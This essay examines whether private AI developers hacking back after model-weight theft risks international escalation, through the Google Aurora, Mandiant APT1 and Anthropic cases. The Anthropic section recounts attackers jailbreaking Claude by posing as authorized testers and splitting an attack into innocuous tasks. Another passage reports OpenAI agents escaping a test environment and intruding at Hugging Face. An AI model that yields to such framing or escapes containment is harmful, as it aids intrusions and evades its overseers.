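# Hack-back and active cyber defense by private AI developers as an escalation risk

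## What hack-back is, and why stolen AI models raise the question

Hack-back means that the victim of a computer intrusion, or someone acting for the victim, enters the suspected intruder's computers without permission. It is the most aggressive form of active cyber defense, a range of measures beyond guarding one's own network, the mildest of which include decoy files. Americans have argued over hack-back for more than a decade. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, date the high point of the early debate to around 2014, when officials and companies warned that online theft of intellectual property probably cost the US economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year. US law prohibited hack-back by private companies at the time, and it still does when a company acts on its own initiative.

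The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have a particular reason to want to hack back. Suppose a security engineer at one of them notices several hundred gigabytes leaving a storage server overnight and discovers that the data is the company's newest model. The engineer traces it to a rented server in another country and, as far as the engineer can tell, on to a network belonging to a firm with ties to a rival government. The company could call the FBI and wait, or it could break into the rented server, follow the file to the next machine and delete it there, perhaps before anyone has made a second copy. The company would see this as recovering its property, but officials in the other country would see an American firm breaking into a network on their territory and might well take it for an attack by the United States.

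### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model answers well. The developer saves them as a file, and whoever has the file can run the model. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, but the leading American developers mostly keep theirs secret.

A stolen model is attractive mainly because training a model costs far more than running it. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who directs a center at the research organization RAND and led a study of how to protect weights. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, before counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A thief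 would still need some hardware, people who understand machine learning, and perhaps details of the model's design that the weights do not fully reveal, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes". The figures are more than two years old, but the argument depends only on the gap between them.

A thief also escapes the developer's control. A developer can monitor what customers ask its model and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the copy can also train away the refusals the developer built in. For Nevo this mattered more than lost competitive advantage, because a model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after its developer has released a better one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts more weight on rivalry between states, arguing that a successful theft could erase years of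 technological lead and make an AI race worse. A developer that wants to pursue a stolen model can therefore cite public safety or national security as well as property rights, which would usually be harder for a manufacturer whose product design was stolen.

Distillation is another way to get the same abilities. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* describes it as training a less capable model on another model's outputs. Researchers routinely use it for legitimate purposes. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* summarizes a September 8, 2026 advisory in which US agencies acknowledged this but accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

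The difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights matters a good deal for hack-back. Someone who distills a model does so as a customer and has to keep sending it questions. Those questions pass through the developer's own systems, where the developer can study them and close the accounts. The result is a new model with its own weights, which imitates the original more or less well. Someone who steals the weights has an exact copy and needs nothing further from the developer. That copy sits on a disk in a particular place, so only theft leaves the developer with something to retrieve.

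Even then, there may be no trail to follow, because an employee who carries the weights out on a drive leaves no foreign server for the company to break into. Nevo calculated that if 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%.

### Whether it has happened

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. The report is a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations.

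The nearest thing to one since then seems to be a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses and does not build frontier models. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. About five weeks later it revised this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 writes that the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights but does not say that they took them.

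Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks tied its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. The company hired an outside security firm and went to the police. Nothing about the case suggests a foreign state collecting frontier technology. It is a precedent for the scenario above only in that Fireworks needed weeks to learn what the intruders had touched.

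The thin record of weight theft is only mildly reassuring, because a developer could have lost its weights without knowing it, or could know and have kept quiet. Nevo's main example of a sophisticated breach was the SolarWinds operation. Hackers whom analysts link to Russian foreign intelligence used a routine software update to plant hidden access in 18,000 organizations, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit. They went undetected for about 14 months. Nevo added that private companies often play down what they have lost.

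### From reading logs to deleting the copy

The main American law that applies to hack-back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) also makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. Practically every device on the internet counts as a protected computer, including devices abroad. The act has no exemption for victims, so a company whose model weights have been stolen has no more right to enter the thief's computer than a stranger has.

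What a company may do therefore depends heavily on who owns the machine it acts on, as Cooper and colleagues stress. A company has wide freedom on its own network, where it can read its logs, monitor traffic and block what looks malicious. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has protected companies from liability for such monitoring, though that law has lapsed more than once. If model weights were stolen, the logs would record how much data left, when it left and the first address it went to, but usually not where it went next.

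Decoys also do not require the defender to enter anyone else's computer. A honeypot is a fake system built to attract intruders and record what they do. A tarpit responds to intruders very slowly to waste their time, and a sinkhole diverts malicious traffic to a machine the defender controls. An AI developer could leave a large, plausible but worthless weights file where an intruder would look first.

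The law becomes unclear with beacons, which are code or data hidden in a file to report its location after a theft. The company plants the beacon on its own network, but the beacon runs on a machine belonging to the thief or a third party and sends data back from there. Cooper and colleagues think that this transmission could count as unauthorized under federal and state law. Defenders of beacons reply that thieves consent to whatever is in the files they take. Beacons are also hard to use with model weights. A file of bare numbers runs nothing by itself, so the beacon would have to be in the software or documents stored alongside it, and a careful thief would open those on a machine with no internet connection.

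The intermediate server comes next along the trail. Intruders rarely send stolen data straight home. They pass it through machines they have rented or hacked, whose owners may have no idea. If the owner agrees to let the company look, the company has authorization and the problem mostly goes away. US law draws its line at entry without that agreement, which is an offense under the act however good the company's reasons. A company in a hurry would be tempted to cross that line here first, because asking permission takes time and may tip off the thief.

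Breaking into the thief's own network is well over the legal line, and it can violate other laws. Many states, including New York, California and Virginia, have their own hacking statutes. Britain, Germany and China also criminalize unauthorized entry, so a company that broke into a network in one of those countries would risk the arrest of any staff and the seizure of any offices it had there.

Deleting the stolen weights would add damage to trespass, because the company would be sending a command to destroy data on a computer it has no permission to use. That closely matches the wording of section 1030(a)(5)(A), which makes no exception for data that the computer's owner stole. Deletion may also achieve little. Opponents of hack-back have long pointed out that hackers recover quickly even from coordinated police operations. Their argument is stronger for model weights, because anyone can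 copy a file in minutes and the company could never be sure it had found every copy. Deletion might work in the first hours. After that, the better reason to enter the computer would be to learn who has the model and how far it has spread.

Supporters of private operations sometimes point to section 1030(f) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity of government agencies. No court has decided whether a company working on an agency's behalf can rely on this exemption, and Cooper and colleagues consider it unlikely that a court would extend it to a company acting without government direction. They also warned in March 2026, five months before a presidential memorandum created a federal program for private cyber operations, that the act remains in force regardless of any executive order. The act also allows civil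 suits, so the owner of a wrongly identified server could sue the company even if prosecutors declined to bring charges.

### Who did it, and who answers for it

Technical attribution means finding out who carried out an intrusion. Investigators compare tools, addresses and habits with those of earlier cases, and they have become much better at it since the hack-back debate began. They still make mistakes, partly because intruders imitate one another and hide behind other people's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that reached internal data at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the intrusion came from OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment, so striking back at whoever was behind it would have meant attacking another American AI company.

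State responsibility is the legal question of whether a private party's act counts as the act of a state. An investigator can identify the thieves by name and still not know whether a government directed them. If an American company responds by entering a foreign network, the government there likewise has to decide whether it is dealing with a private offender or with the United States. Forensic evidence will not settle that, because a company acting alone could use the same tools and addresses as one acting with Washington's quiet approval.

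A wrong answer on either point can lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not either side intended it. The conflict intensifies if the company deletes its stolen file and the other state wipes the company's servers in return. It widens if that state also attacks the company's cloud provider, or if the US government steps in on the company's side. Cooper and colleagues warn companies that hitting back at state-backed hackers may draw a more capable attacker and put them in the middle of a dispute between two governments.

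Hack-back can lead to escalation even when neither side has hostile intentions. Measures that one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other, which then takes measures of its own, and both can end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this mechanism the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when defensive measures look the same as offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Breaking into a network fits the first condition closely. The access that lets a company search for a stolen file would also let it read everything else on the machine or disable it, and the people who discover the intruder have to guess its purpose. If they guess that it is an attack, a natural precaution is to break into American networks for warning of the next one, and the Americans who discover that intrusion will have to guess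 its purpose too.

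## Google's response to the Operation Aurora intrusion in 2010

Google is the best-known American company to have entered a foreign computer after a theft. In December 2009 it found that hackers apparently working from China had broken into its network and copied valuable software, and its engineers followed them as far as a computer in Taiwan. Security researchers named the hackers' campaign Operation Aurora. Google's response is the closest precedent for a developer chasing stolen model weights, since the thieves took a file from a leading American technology company that suspected a foreign state.

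### What the intruders took

Google first disclosed the intrusion publicly in *A new approach to China* (2010), a January 12 blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. Drummond wrote that in mid-December Google had detected a sophisticated attack from China that stole intellectual property. The attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, which Google was notifying while it worked with "the relevant U.S. authorities". He believed that a main goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers seemed to have accessed only two accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the contents of messages.

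Drummond then announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant closing it. He said executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of Google's employees in China, presumably to protect them. He did not identify the stolen intellectual property or mention a computer in Taiwan or any US surveillance orders. Those details came out later, mostly from anonymous sources.

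In April the Deccan Herald published an account from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of Google's investigation. According to this person, the intruders stole source code for Gaia, the program that lets people sign in once and use nearly all of Google's services. The theft began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message and opened a website that infected their computer. From there the intruders reached the computers of software developers in California and then the developers' code repository. The theft took less than two days. The intruders sent the code to servers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company that knew nothing about it, and public accounts don't trace the code any further.

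### The computer in Taiwan

Two days after Drummond's post, David Sanger and John Markoff reported in *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (The New York Times, 2010) that Google had begun "a secret counteroffensive" in December. Its engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attacks. On it, they found traces of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. They alerted American intelligence and law enforcement officials only after this discovery, and the officials helped them gather evidence that the organizers were on the Chinese mainland.

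Google publicly confirmed the intrusion, the theft and the twenty or more other targets, but the figure of 33 and the names of the companies come from an unnamed government consultant who had spoken with the investigators. Google engineers discussed the takeover of the Taiwanese server in interviews with The New York Times, which did not name them.

It was still unclear how the engineers got in when Harris (2014) reviewed the episode in *Google’s secret NSA alliance*. Permission from the machine's owner would have made the entry lawful, but the little available evidence suggests there was none. Chao (2010), in *Google attacks used addresses based in Taiwan*, relayed a report that five of the six internet addresses used in the attacks belonged to Era Digital Media, a Taiwanese entertainment company, and the sixth to a financial software firm. Era's representatives said they were not aware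 of the matter. The head of internet crime investigations at Taiwan's national police said his department had received no information about the addresses, so Google had probably not gone through the police. Neither statement settles the question, because no report identifies the machine that Google entered, and a spokesperson might not know what a technician had agreed to.

Google learned from the entry how broad the campaign was. Its engineers doubted that anyone but a government could have organized something so large, but they conceded that even control of the server had not given them airtight evidence of who was behind it. James Lewis, a security expert who had consulted for the White House, was sure that Beijing was responsible but also that the case would not hold up in court. Investigators later traced the attacks to computers at two campuses in China but acknowledged that the true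 source might be elsewhere. There is no account of Google recovering the stolen code.

### Whether Google broke the law

In a 2010 manual quoted in *Shot in the Dark* (Parker, 2022), the Justice Department's computer crime section told victims, "Do Not Hack into or Damage the Source Computer." The section warned that doing so might be illegal whatever the motive, and that most attacks come through the computers of unwitting third parties. If the Taiwanese server belonged to an entertainment company, Google's case closely fits the warning about third parties.

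*Proposing a Self-Help Privilege for Victims of Cyber Attacks* (Huang 2014) concludes that Google probably committed a federal misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in prison. Reading the server's logs without the owner's permission would have been enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Huang thinks Google was safe from civil suits because they require more tangible harm, such as over $5,000 in damage, and Google does not seem to have damaged anything.

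Harris is more lenient. He compares Google to a homeowner who follows a robber back to his house, and he draws the legal line at removing or deleting data. The comparison works for tracing the intruders, but Google went further, like a homeowner who enters the robber's house and reads his papers, which is trespassing even if he takes nothing.

There is no public record of a prosecution, or of a protest from Taiwan. Google has since set up a unit for disrupting hackers, so the episode does not seem to have deterred the company. Huang argues that the Obama administration implicitly approved of Google's actions, because Secretary of State Hillary Clinton responded by questioning China's behavior and praising Google. Her response is weak evidence of approval, since she did not mention the server and made her first statement two days before the press reported that Google had entered it.

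Huang is more persuasive about the order of events. Google entered the server before it knew it had information the government would want. If the intruder had been a lone teenager, Google would have taken the same legal risk and might have had no support from the government.

### Washington and the NSA

Nextgov's *Clinton queries China about Google's cyberattack allegations* (2010) reported that Clinton, in a short first statement on the day of Drummond's post, said Google had briefed the government and that she looked to Beijing for an explanation. Others in the administration were more careful. President Obama had not commented publicly on the attack by January 14, and Sanger and Markoff attributed his silence partly to uncertainty about who was responsible. Alec Ross, one of Clinton's advisers, said the State Department "is not the foreign policy arm of Google", according to Space Daily.

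A week later, in *Internet Freedom*, Clinton (2010) asked the Chinese authorities for a thorough and transparent review of the intrusions. She said that countries or individuals who carry out cyber attacks should face consequences, and that "an attack on one nation's networks can be an attack on all". She made no exception for victims who hack back, so a critic could have cited the principle against what Google did in Taiwan.

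In February 2010, *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks* (Nakashima, 2010) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Google was finalizing an agreement with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency responsible for electronic spying and for protecting government systems. The sources said Google had approached the NSA shortly after the attacks. Under the agreement, they said, the NSA would help Google understand the intruders' methods and assess its own defenses, and Google might share samples of malicious code. The NSA would not see users' searches or email. It also would not try to identify the attackers, which the sources considered nearly impossible after the fact. Google and the NSA declined to comment.

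The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA the same day for its records on any such arrangement. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and the group sued. In May 2012 a federal appeals court sided with the agency. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, Brown (2012) wrote for the court that a relationship between the NSA and any private company is an "activity" of the agency, which a 1959 law allows it to keep secret, regardless of who made the first contact. Press reports did not change this, because the NSA had never officially acknowledged working with Google.

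The judges' ruling was about public records, but it also bears on escalation. If a foreign government suspects an American company of acting for Washington, neither that government nor the company can count on the NSA to say whether the suspicion is correct, even if the company acted alone.

### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government responded to the accusation and the criticism of its censorship but did not mention the server in Taiwan. A Commerce Ministry spokesman said that trade with the United States would not suffer whatever Google decided, but that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law. The government's tone hardened after Clinton's speech. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech*, Ma (2010) did not mention Google but called China "a major victim of hacking" and urged the United States to stop using internet freedom as an excuse to attack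 China.

*Secretary's Internet Freedom Speech* (2010), a confidential cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing that later leaked, reports one contact's claim that President Hu Jintao had given guidance not to let the issue seriously disrupt relations. Another contact said that many Chinese citizens saw Google's announcement as part of a joint campaign with the US government to impose American values. He cited a dinner that Clinton had held for technology executives, including Google's, five days before Drummond's post, and Google's donations to Obama's election campaign. A technology industry consultant told the embassy that key Chinese officials and military leaders already feared a surprise American cyberattack on all of China's critical infrastructure. He expected the speech and Google's recent actions to worsen that fear.

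These remarks are secondhand, from people whose names the published cable conceals, and they concern Google's announcement and Clinton's speech but do not mention the server in Taiwan. Even so, the suspicion rested on a dinner and some campaign donations rather than on forensic evidence or the legal rules of state responsibility.

### The surveillance orders

Google may have lost surveillance records more sensitive than its source code. In January 2010 an unnamed source told Computerworld that the intruders had reached a system Google used to comply with search warrants, a report that the ACLU picked up at the time. Nakashima (2013) gave a much fuller account in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, citing current and former US officials who also spoke anonymously. They said the intruders had entered a database covering thousands of court orders for the surveillance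 of email accounts. The most sensitive were classified orders against foreign targets such as spies. Chinese intelligence could have used these to learn which of its agents in the United States were under investigation, then pulled them out or used them to feed the Americans false information.

David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, appeared to corroborate the claim in April 2013 when he said that hackers had also looked for accounts under wiretap orders at his company. According to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, he later explained that he had been drawing on what he had read about Aurora and had not meant to cite any Microsoft findings. The claim therefore rests on anonymous officials. A Chinese embassy spokesman told Nakashima that his government had seen no hard evidence for such allegations.

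If the officials were right, the theft from Google was also an operation by one country's intelligence service against another's. Google's technicians discovered this only while responding to the breach. A company that follows an intruder into a foreign server cannot know beforehand whether it will encounter such an operation, perhaps one its own government is quietly watching.

The discovery also led to a dispute between Google and the US government. The company told the FBI about the database, and the FBI's director briefed Obama. But when an FBI agent came to Google's headquarters to investigate, the company refused access because it had no guarantee about how far the inquiry would go. The dispute lasted months, and the FBI eventually found no damage to national security. News of the dispute would have corrected anyone in Beijing who thought Google was an arm of the US government, but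 the press didn't report it for three years.

### Why it did not escalate

It helped that the computer was in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and could have protested, but that would have led others to ask why it cared about that server. Taiwan's government relies on American support and had little reason to object. Stolen model weights might also pass through a third country, and a company that found them there would be in much the same position as Google. But a thief who wants to use a frontier model has to move it to a data center with enough specialized chips, and a thief working for a state would probably choose one in that state. The company would then have to enter the rival state's networks to reach that copy.

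Google also looked without destroying anything. It could limit the harm in other ways, because the stolen code was useful to the thieves mainly as a guide to weaknesses in a system that Google still ran and could change. Within hours of disclosing the intrusion, Google said it would turn on a new layer of encryption for Gmail. An AI developer whose weights are stolen has no equivalent remedy. The weights go on working however well the developer secures its own servers afterwards, so it will be much more tempted to delete them. Officials will also find it easier to call an American company's actions an attack if it has wiped a machine than if it has only read the logs.

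Publicity probably helped too. By disclosing the intrusion within a month and linking it to censorship, Google shifted the dispute to an issue on which it could retaliate lawfully, by leaving. In March it began sending its mainland search traffic to Hong Kong. An AI developer with no business in the rival country would not have that option. It would also have reason to keep quiet about stolen weights, because investors and potential thieves would learn from an announcement that a copy was outside its control. Speaking up also had drawbacks in 2010. One of the embassy's contacts complained that Clinton's speech had energized the officials who wanted tighter control of the internet.

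It is hard to say how much Google's conduct helped avoid escalation, because neither government wanted a crisis. Hu reportedly wanted to protect relations, and Obama was pursuing what Sanger and Markoff called "a new era of cautious cooperation" with China. A developer that entered a Chinese network today would do so only months after US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

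## Private companies that publicly accuse foreign states, from Mandiant to Anthropic

In 2010 Google said its attackers were in China but did not say who they worked for. Three years later Mandiant, an American firm that investigated break-ins for other companies, accused a specific unit of the Chinese army and published its street address. Publishing an accusation is lawful, and it can disrupt hackers without anyone entering their computers. But a foreign government may not believe the accuser's account of how it got its evidence.

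### The case against Unit 61398

Mandiant had faced criticism for blaming China without showing its evidence, according to Securosis' *Mandiant Verifies, but Don’t Expect the Floodgates to Open*. On February 19, 2013, Mandiant published its evidence at length in *APT1*. APT1 was the firm's name for a group of hackers who had broken into at least 141 organizations in 20 industries since 2006. Of these victims, 115 were in the United States. The hackers kept their access for 356 days on average and copied blueprints, manufacturing processes, pricing documents and executives' email. They took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months, equal to thirteen 500-gigabyte model files.

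The hackers usually reached their victims through "hop points", computers they had hijacked from third parties. Over two years, Mandiant observed 1,905 logins to these machines through Remote Desktop, a program for controlling a computer from a distance. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese and 788 belonged to four large networks in Shanghai. In 97% of the sessions, the hackers' own computers used a keyboard layout for simplified Chinese. Someone could fake any one of these details, but Mandiant doubted that an impostor had done so for years without making a mistake.

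To establish the link to the army, Mandiant relied on public documents, including academic papers, recruitment notices and a construction contract. According to these documents, Unit 61398 was in a twelve-story building in Pudong, the part of Shanghai that two of the four networks served. The unit recruited people who knew English and computer security. In an internal memo that Mandiant found online, managers at the state-owned China Telecom agreed to provide the unit with fiber-optic connections, citing national defense.

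The evidence that the hackers were in Shanghai was strong, but their link to the army was circumstantial, and no particular hacker had been traced to the building. Mandiant conceded that another large, secret organization might be doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, though it considered this unlikely. Joe Stewart, an expert at a rival firm, was less convinced of the army link, telling The Christian Science Monitor in *State role in cyberespionage campaign?* that he saw "a lot of weird coincidence" but no hard proof.

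Mandiant also argued that senior members of the Communist Party must have directed the spying, because the army answers to the party. This is the weakest part of its case. But the report's lead author, Visi Stark, later described a "Wild West" in which the army's hacking units did whatever they wanted and fought one another over hijacked machines, in Zero Day's interview *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be*. An army's acts count as its state's acts either way, but a government choosing a response would want to know whether it faced a national policy or a badly supervised unit.

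### From the report to the indictments

China's Defense Ministry replied the next day. It said that Mandiant had relied only on internet addresses, which hackers hijack almost daily, and that countries had no agreed definition of a hacking attack. Mandiant had also cited the keyboard settings and the memo, though neither closed the gap Stewart had pointed out. A ministry spokesman, Geng Yansheng, added that many attacks on the Chinese army came from American addresses but that he was not accusing the US government. This avoided both a direct accusation against Washington and the kind of inference the ministry had just criticized.

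The White House was careful too, saying it had repeatedly raised cyber-theft with Chinese leaders, including military officials, according to Reuters' *Chinese Defence Ministry denies U.S. accusations of hacking attacks*. In April 2013 the United States and China agreed to set up a working group on cyber security.

The hackers responded sooner than the diplomats did. Mandiant had released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and fingerprints of malicious files, so that other companies could find the same intruders. Stark said that the hackers then abandoned or dismantled much of their network. He also understood that the Chinese army had suspended its hacking for a while and later moved the unit's people elsewhere. Stark was assessing his own work, and he acknowledged a debate about whether the effect lasted.

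Beijing's response was much stronger when the US government made the accusation itself. On May 19, 2014, prosecutors announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking five companies and a labor union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* called these the first charges against state actors for this type of hacking. The announcement listed 31 counts and credited the FBI with the investigation, without mentioning Mandiant. But Mandiant had exposed one of the defendants, Wang Dong, under his nickname, UglyGorilla. China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, according to Tandon (2014) in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*.

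### Whether Mandiant hacked back

Mandiant's report did not explain how its investigators had watched the hackers log in to other people's computers, but Stark did years later. Mandiant would offer to build a new server for the owner of a hijacked one if the owner left the old one running and let Mandiant monitor it. The owner's consent made this lawful, whereas there is no evidence that Google had permission to enter the computer in Taiwan. Mandiant still faced legal risk because it was unclear who would be liable if the hackers used a monitored server against someone else.

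Mandiant's staff saw terabytes of stolen files pass through the servers and often captured the passwords needed to decrypt them. They also wanted to hide malicious documents among the files going to the hackers, but the company's lawyers refused. An AI developer could use the same method to see where its model weights were going, but only if it was already watching the right server. Mandiant had time because the hackers used the same machines for years, but someone stealing weights may need a server for only one night.

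In his June 2018 book *The Perfect Weapon*, David Sanger, one of the reporters who had described Google's counteroffensive, wrote that Mandiant's investigators had "reached back through the network to activate the cameras on the hackers' own laptops". He wrote that he sat beside the investigators and watched the hackers at work. CyberScoop's *FireEye denies ‘hack back’ claims detailed in new book* quotes the passage. Switching on the cameras without permission would almost certainly have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

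FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, denied that its investigators had ever hacked back and said Sanger had seen videos from "consensual security monitoring" (Federal Times, 2018). Sanger replied that this had not been his understanding at the time but was a reasonable explanation. Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's chief security officer when the APT1 report came out, thought Sanger had mistaken reconstructed Remote Desktop sessions for camera footage (blog post republished by Vulners, 2018). Bejtlich had briefed reporters on the investigation and said nobody had shown them images from the hackers' laptops.

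His theory explains how Sanger could have watched the hackers' work but not how he could have seen their clothes. A Remote Desktop recording shows the screen of the computer the hacker controls, and Bejtlich admitted he had no idea where the leather jackets came from. Stark's interview suggests one possibility. The hackers also used the hijacked servers for personal browsing, to get around Chinese censorship, so personal pictures might have passed through machines that Mandiant was lawfully monitoring. Nobody involved has said that this is what Sanger saw.

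Mandiant's denial is more likely to be true than Sanger's allegation. Several people who would have known about an intrusion rejected the story, the lawyers had vetoed a similar idea, and Sanger partly withdrew the claim. But outsiders could not check, because Mandiant held the recordings and almost everyone who could testify was a current or former employee. The Chinese army could have examined the laptops for traces of an intrusion, but publishing the results would have meant admitting that the laptops belonged to its hackers. Industry insiders also told CyberScoop that rumors of hacking back were common in their business, so Mandiant's stated policy did not settle the matter.

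A state that discovers an American company knows a lot about its hackers is in a similar position. Lawful monitoring and a break-in can produce the same photographs, names and lists of addresses. In 2013 Mandiant could not easily have shown Beijing that it had acted lawfully, because it kept the monitoring program secret even from most of its own staff. A developer in Mandiant's position could keep the server owners' written consent and complete logs for a neutral investigator to inspect. Giving these records only to the FBI would help the developer under American law but might strengthen suspicion abroad that the US government had been involved from the start.

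### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could observe the hackers it accused without monitoring anyone else's servers, because they were using its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, a programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

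The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms conducting authorized tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Over ten days, Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts, notified victims and shared information with the authorities.

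This could not lead to a dispute about cameras, because Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions and Claude's work as they passed through its systems. Neither would have passed through them if the hackers had been running a stolen copy of Claude.

Anthropic published far less evidence than Mandiant had. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or name the organizations they had targeted. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for blaming China in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. They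 mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

Office hours are easy to imitate. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine it because the report contained no technical indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing they could act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That may well have helped those organizations defend themselves, but it could not persuade anyone else that the accusation was correct.

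Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives or the hackers' identity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, according to The Stack. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American service that was likely to catch them. She speculated that they had wanted Washington to notice, in which case Anthropic's public accusation would have helped them.

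In a brief reply for Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and rejected smears "under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). His reply did not mention the US government. He had been much harsher in March, after American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking, when he called the United States the world's leading "hacking empire" (Xinhua, *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack*, 2025).

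Anthropic has since become somewhat more cautious about who was responsible. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, calls the 2025 operation a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign and warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team. Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude. AI therefore weakens the kind of argument Mandiant made in 2013, when it inferred from the scale of the hacking that a large organization must be responsible. A company that finds a very capable intruder accessing its model weights can no longer assume that the intruder works for a government.

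### Whether private accusations calm or commit governments

Governments often withhold some of what they know about foreign hackers because an accusation can expose how they spy. A company can make the accusation for them. CyberScoop argued that the APT1 report let Washington shame China without revealing its sources, and noted that senior officials had backed the findings while declassifying little to support them. Some people also think private accusations reduce tension, since the accused government can deny them without having to answer another state.

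Beijing's behavior fits this view. It denied the accusations from Mandiant and Anthropic, but it suspended talks after the 2014 indictments. But an indictment also exposes named officers to arrest if they travel, so Beijing might have reacted as strongly to the penalty as to the identity of the accuser.

The opposite worry is that a company can pressure a government into acting. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argued that rival powers often keep quiet about each other's covert operations to stop a conflict from widening. During the Korean War, Washington knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting American ones but did not publicize it. Companies have no such understanding with foreign states. Stark and his colleagues published their report partly because they wanted the US government to act, and they gave the NSA and the FBI only about two days' notice.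 Nobody has shown that the report caused the indictments, but it made the problem harder for officials to handle quietly.

It also gave Beijing reasons to suspect coordination. Stark had spent years developing hacking tools for American intelligence agencies, and Mandiant employed former government investigators. The NSA and the FBI received drafts of the report, and Mandiant removed one indicator at their request because it concerned a continuing investigation. Stark says he was frustrated with the government and wanted to publish before officials could object. A Chinese analyst who learned the same facts could reasonably conclude that Washington had approved the report. More recently, AI companies' complaints about distillation reappeared in an official US advisory, and Beijing objected to it (AP, 2026).

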